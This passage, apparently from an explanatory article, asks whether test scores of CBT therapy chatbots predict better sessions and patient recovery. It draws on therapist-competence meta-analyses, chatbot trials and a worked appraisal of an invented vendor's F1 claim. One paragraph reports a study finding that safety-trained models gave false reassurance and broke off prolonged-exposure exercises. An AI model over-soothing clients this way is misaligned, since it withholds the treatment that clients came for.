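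No published study seems to correlate recognition scores with session quality across a good number of models. CBT-Bench comes closest, because three of its models have both recognition scores and expert grades for single replies. Llama-3.1-405B wrote the best replies but had the lowest score of the three for recognizing distortions, though those scores were less than a point apart. It also had the best score on narrow beliefs, yet GPT-4o scored far higher than Llama-3.1-8B on beliefs and wrote worse replies. Three models are too few to settle the question, since a study would need about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

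Researchers have studied exam scores slightly more. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, the model with the best exam score got the lowest rating for its replies. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) tested the knowledge and single replies of language models and trainee therapists before and after giving them training material. This design is useful because it can show whether the same material improves both knowledge and replies, though a single reply is still very different from a whole session.

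A model can also score well on one aspect of a reply and badly on another. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the client deliberately revisits the memory of the trauma. All four scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging what the client had said. In the most severe scenarios, three of them scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They offered false reassurance or steered the client's attention back to the present, which interrupts the exercise.

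Suhas and colleagues blame safety training for the models' poor performance, and a model trained to soothe people could plausibly be bad at this therapy. But a panel of three language models did the grading, and it penalised some behaviour that could be sensible in another setting. For example, a chatbot that is alone with a very distressed trauma survivor perhaps should stop the exercise.

### Do more competent therapists get better results?

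Even if a higher score led to better sessions, patients would benefit only if better sessions improved recovery. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this in human therapists for decades. They have raters score recorded sessions for adherence (whether therapists use the prescribed techniques) or competence (how well they use them), then correlate the ratings with patients' improvement.

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies and found almost no relationship between therapists' adherence or competence and treatment outcome. One explanation, they wrote, is that adherence and competence play little role in symptom change. They also warned that results varied so much between studies that readers should treat the averages with caution. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity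 (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, updated the analysis with 62 studies and summarised two other meta-analyses. One covers only CBT, and the other, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* by Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), covers therapy for children and adolescents.

| Meta-analysis | Adherence and outcome | Competence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 |
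| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, 2014 (CBT only) | Not significant | 0.24 (0.38 for depression) |
| Collyer and colleagues | 0.10 | Not significant |
| Power and colleagues, most studies | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues, studies that separate out differences between therapists | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

The 2010 figures weren't significant either. The CBT figures are the most relevant to CBT chatbots, but they rest on only seven studies.

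A correlation of 0.17 is small. If competence and improvement both follow a bell curve, about 55% of patients whose therapist is in the more competent half will improve more than the typical patient, compared with 45% of the other patients.

The true relationship may be stronger, for several reasons. The first is that competence ratings contain a lot of error, which drags correlations towards zero:

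observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the competence ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

In the study by Roth and colleagues, agreement between experienced tutors was only 0.42. If that were typical, and the outcome measure had a reliability of 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.17 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.17 / √(0.42 × 0.85), or 0.28. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.80 instead, the true correlation would be 0.21.

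Therapists in clinical trials also vary unusually little in competence, because researchers train and supervise them to keep standards up. If competence varied twice as much in ordinary clinics, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.33 there instead of 0.17. Power and colleagues also make the point about limited variation, but without this calculation. They add that some early studies used crude substitutes for competence, such as counting how often a therapist made a certain kind of comment.

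Raters also see only part of a treatment. In the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed, they rated about a third of sessions on average. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that patients influence how therapists behave, so a reliable rating takes several sessions.

A correlation can miss a relationship that exists only at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady rise in outcomes with competence. But the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes, and the least competent tenth had the worst. If chatbots follow the same pattern, replacing a very poor one would help patients more than making small improvements to a decent one.

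The correlation may also overstate how much competence helps clients. A cooperative client who is already improving makes it easier to run a good session, so some of the correlation may come from clients making their therapists look competent. Competent therapists may also have other helpful qualities, such as warmth, that explain much of the correlation. When researchers separated out differences between therapists, the correlation between competence and outcome fell to 0.03, though this is a rough estimate from seven samples, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.21. In such studies, Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 for treatment integrity, which combines adherence and competence, but from only three samples and with inconsistent definitions.

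Nobody has shown that these figures apply to chatbots, which differ from one another far more than trained therapists do. Even if they do apply, a positive correlation at each step doesn't guarantee one between the first step and the last. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.5 with session quality (an invented figure), and session quality correlates at 0.17 with recovery. If scores matter to recovery only through session quality, their correlation with recovery is 0.5 × 0.17, or 0.085. Without that assumption, it could lie anywhere in the range

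0.5 × 0.17 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.17²))

which runs from −0.77 to 0.94. It could be negative if, for instance, the training that raised test scores also made chatbots colder in ways that session raters overlook.

### What trials of chatbots have found

A randomised trial avoids this chain of inference by measuring patients directly. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025), the best-known trial of this kind, tested Therabot, a research system built at Dartmouth College. It assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group used it for an average of about six hours over four weeks. At four and eight weeks, their symptoms had fallen significantly more than those of the waiting-list group.

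Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average reduction of 51% in depression symptoms. This is the change within the group that used Therabot, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The trial compared this group with a waiting list, which is a weak comparison because people on it get no attention and have little reason to expect to feel better. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for a trial with an active control.

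Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies from Therabot 13 times. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and an unsupervised one might do worse.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with a general one, which the Therabot trial did not do. They randomised adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to three weeks of ChatMind (a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy), ordinary ChatGPT or nothing, and analysed 147 of them. Relative to the group that received nothing, depression scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

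The two chatbots did about equally well, but with groups of 44 and 60 people, the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a worthwhile advantage for either. The ChatGPT group was also more likely to complete all nine conversations (62%, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group).

Therabot and ChatMind seem to have no published CBT-Bench or CounselingBench scores. ChatGPT does, because at the time it ran mainly on GPT-4o, which did very well on CBT-Bench's exam but barely beat the every-label program at naming distortions. People who talked to ChatGPT still reported less depression than people who did nothing. They may have benefited from something a distortion test doesn't measure, such as putting a problem into words, or they may simply have expected to feel better. With both benchmark scores and depression outcomes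 for only one model, we can't tell whether a model that was better at naming distortions would have helped them more.

Other recent results point in different directions:

- Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study of feedback on internet-based CBT for social anxiety. Anxiety fell almost as much with feedback from AI as with feedback from a human, although participants had expected the human to help more. Internet-based CBT with a therapist's support already works for social anxiety, so this is evidence about AI feedback within an established treatment.
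- Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports a null result for people around the time of pregnancy and birth.
- Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of a model built for mental health for up to 10 weeks. They didn't randomise anyone to a comparison group. People often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved without it.

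Meta-analyses mostly find a modest benefit for depression, but its size varies with the chatbots and comparisons they include. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* pooled 27 trials and found a reduction in depression of 0.55 standard deviations, with low certainty. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies and found a reduction of 0.40 for depression but essentially no benefit for anxiety. A broader analysis of 39 trials, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), found reductions of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, but 35 of the trials had a high risk of bias.

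The estimate for generative AI alone is lower. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials that found a reduction of 0.21 in depression and no significant effect on anxiety. With a stricter method of calculating the margin of error, the effect on depression might be zero. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias.

Much of the benefit also seems to depend on comparing chatbots with little or nothing. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, found a reduction in depression of 0.41 against inactive or minimal comparisons. When chatbots were compared with another conversational program, the average slightly favoured the other program, but this result came from two trials and had a very wide interval. If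 therapy skills are what help people, a chatbot that has them should eventually outperform one that only keeps the conversation going, but trials haven't shown this so far.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Suhas and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials in which the improvement in depression and anxiety had largely disappeared three months later.

### How many chatbots have had an efficacy trial?

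Suhas and colleagues state that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models have undergone rigorous tests of clinical efficacy. The figure comes from a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues, which covered 160 studies of mental health chatbots published between 2020 and 2024. *Cloze* (2026) describes the 16% more exactly as the share of studies of language-model chatbots that tested clinical efficacy.

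That share covers only published studies, and SmarterArticles argues that the share for chatbots in use is almost certainly lower, since many commercial apps never appear in the research literature. The figure also predates the trials of 2025 and 2026. But about half of the studies of older, rule-based chatbots had tested efficacy, so the figure still shows that testing fell behind when the technology changed.

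Safety checks were just as rare. Suhas and colleagues cite another review, by Gaus and colleagues, in which 18% of studies with client-facing systems had a procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm, and 16% screened the model's output for harmful or counter-therapeutic replies.

### When a narrow test is enough

Some tools don't need a trial with patients. Suppose a training course uses a model to highlight possible distortions in practice transcripts, and a tutor checks the labels before students see them. The labels need to be accurate and save the tutor time. A distortion test with scores for each label measures accuracy well if its texts resemble the course's transcripts.

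The same argument applies, with more caution, to tools that draft text for therapists. In internet-based CBT, therapists spend much of their time reading what clients have written and writing replies. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, had clinicians rate text that language models wrote for this purpose, without knowing its source. Evidence already supports the treatment, and a therapist can correct a bad draft before the client reads it. But a busy therapist may approve a plausible draft that misses the point. A better test would compare therapists who use the tool with therapists who don't, and count the errors that reach clients.

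No one is there to catch an unsupervised chatbot's errors, so its developer needs evidence of how patients fare, including those who get worse. Small trials can miss rare harms. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but if a harm occurs in none of 60 people, its true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Suhas and colleagues want every system to pass tests of fidelity to a therapy, false clinical claims, consistency, crisis safety and fairness across groups before deployment. These tests could keep some bad systems away from patients, but passing all five wouldn't show that a system helps people get better.

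The strongest objection to waiting for trials is that many people have no access to a therapist. According to SmarterArticles, the typical country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. For someone with no other help, a waiting list is a relevant comparison because the alternative to a chatbot is no care. This is a good reason to run trials with such people, but not to assume they would benefit, since a chatbot could also lead someone to put off seeking care that is available.

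A chatbot could do more than help with drafting and still not work alone. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz imagines a patient leaving a session with an exercise and a chatbot to guide them through it. The therapist might not hear how it went until a week later, so using the chatbot would require good evidence on safety as well as on the exercise itself.

### Appraising a claim step by step

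Suppose a company says that its therapy chatbot has improved because "distortion F1 rose from 44% to 52%". The company and all the results below are invented, except for the published facts about CBT-CD. A buyer could work through the claim in this order:

1. **Establish what the company measured.** The buyer asks which test it used, how it averaged F1 and whether both versions had the same prompt. The answer is weighted F1 on the 146 texts of CBT-CD, with the same prompt. If the old score had been a macro average, the comparison would end here.

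2. **Compare both scores with the baseline and the experts.** Assigning every label scores 43% on this test, and human experts score 49%. The old version was therefore barely above the baseline, and the new one is above the experts. It may have learned the annotators' habits, or it may have seen the answers, which are public.

3. **Allow for chance and for selection.** The company resamples the texts and finds a 95% interval for the gain of 1 to 15 points. But it also admits to trying 20 prompts on these texts and reporting the best one, so some of the gain is probably luck.

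4. **Find out which labels improved.** F1 for all-or-nothing thinking rose from 50% to 80%. That label makes up nearly a fifth of the answer key, so it accounts for about five of the eight points. The company has mostly built a better detector of all-or-nothing thinking.

5. **Repeat the test on new texts.** Clinicians label 300 unpublished messages, including some undistorted ones and some with altered wording or facts. The gain shrinks to 3 points, with a margin of 5 either way. It could now be zero.

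6. **Compare whole sessions.** Each version holds 50 sessions with a similar mix of clients, and clinicians rate them without knowing which version they are reading. The new version scores 0.2 standard deviations higher, with a margin of about 0.4. The clinicians also count dangerous replies separately.

7. **Estimate what patients could gain.** If the 0.2 is real, and the correlation of 0.17 from human therapists reflects cause and effect in chatbots too, patients would improve by 0.2 × 0.17, or 0.034 standard deviations. On a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points, that is less than a fifth of a point. A trial needs roughly 16 / d² people in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations, which here comes to about 14,000 per group.

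8. **Match the decision to the use.** A training course could try the new version for highlighting all-or-nothing thinking, if its precision on that label holds up on the new messages. A clinic that wants an unsupervised chatbot should ignore the eight points and ask for a trial of the whole system against a fair alternative, with follow-up of at least several months. Since no company can run such a trial for every update, the clinic should also ask it to repeat the session and safety tests each time, to check that a new version hasn't become worse than the one in the trial.
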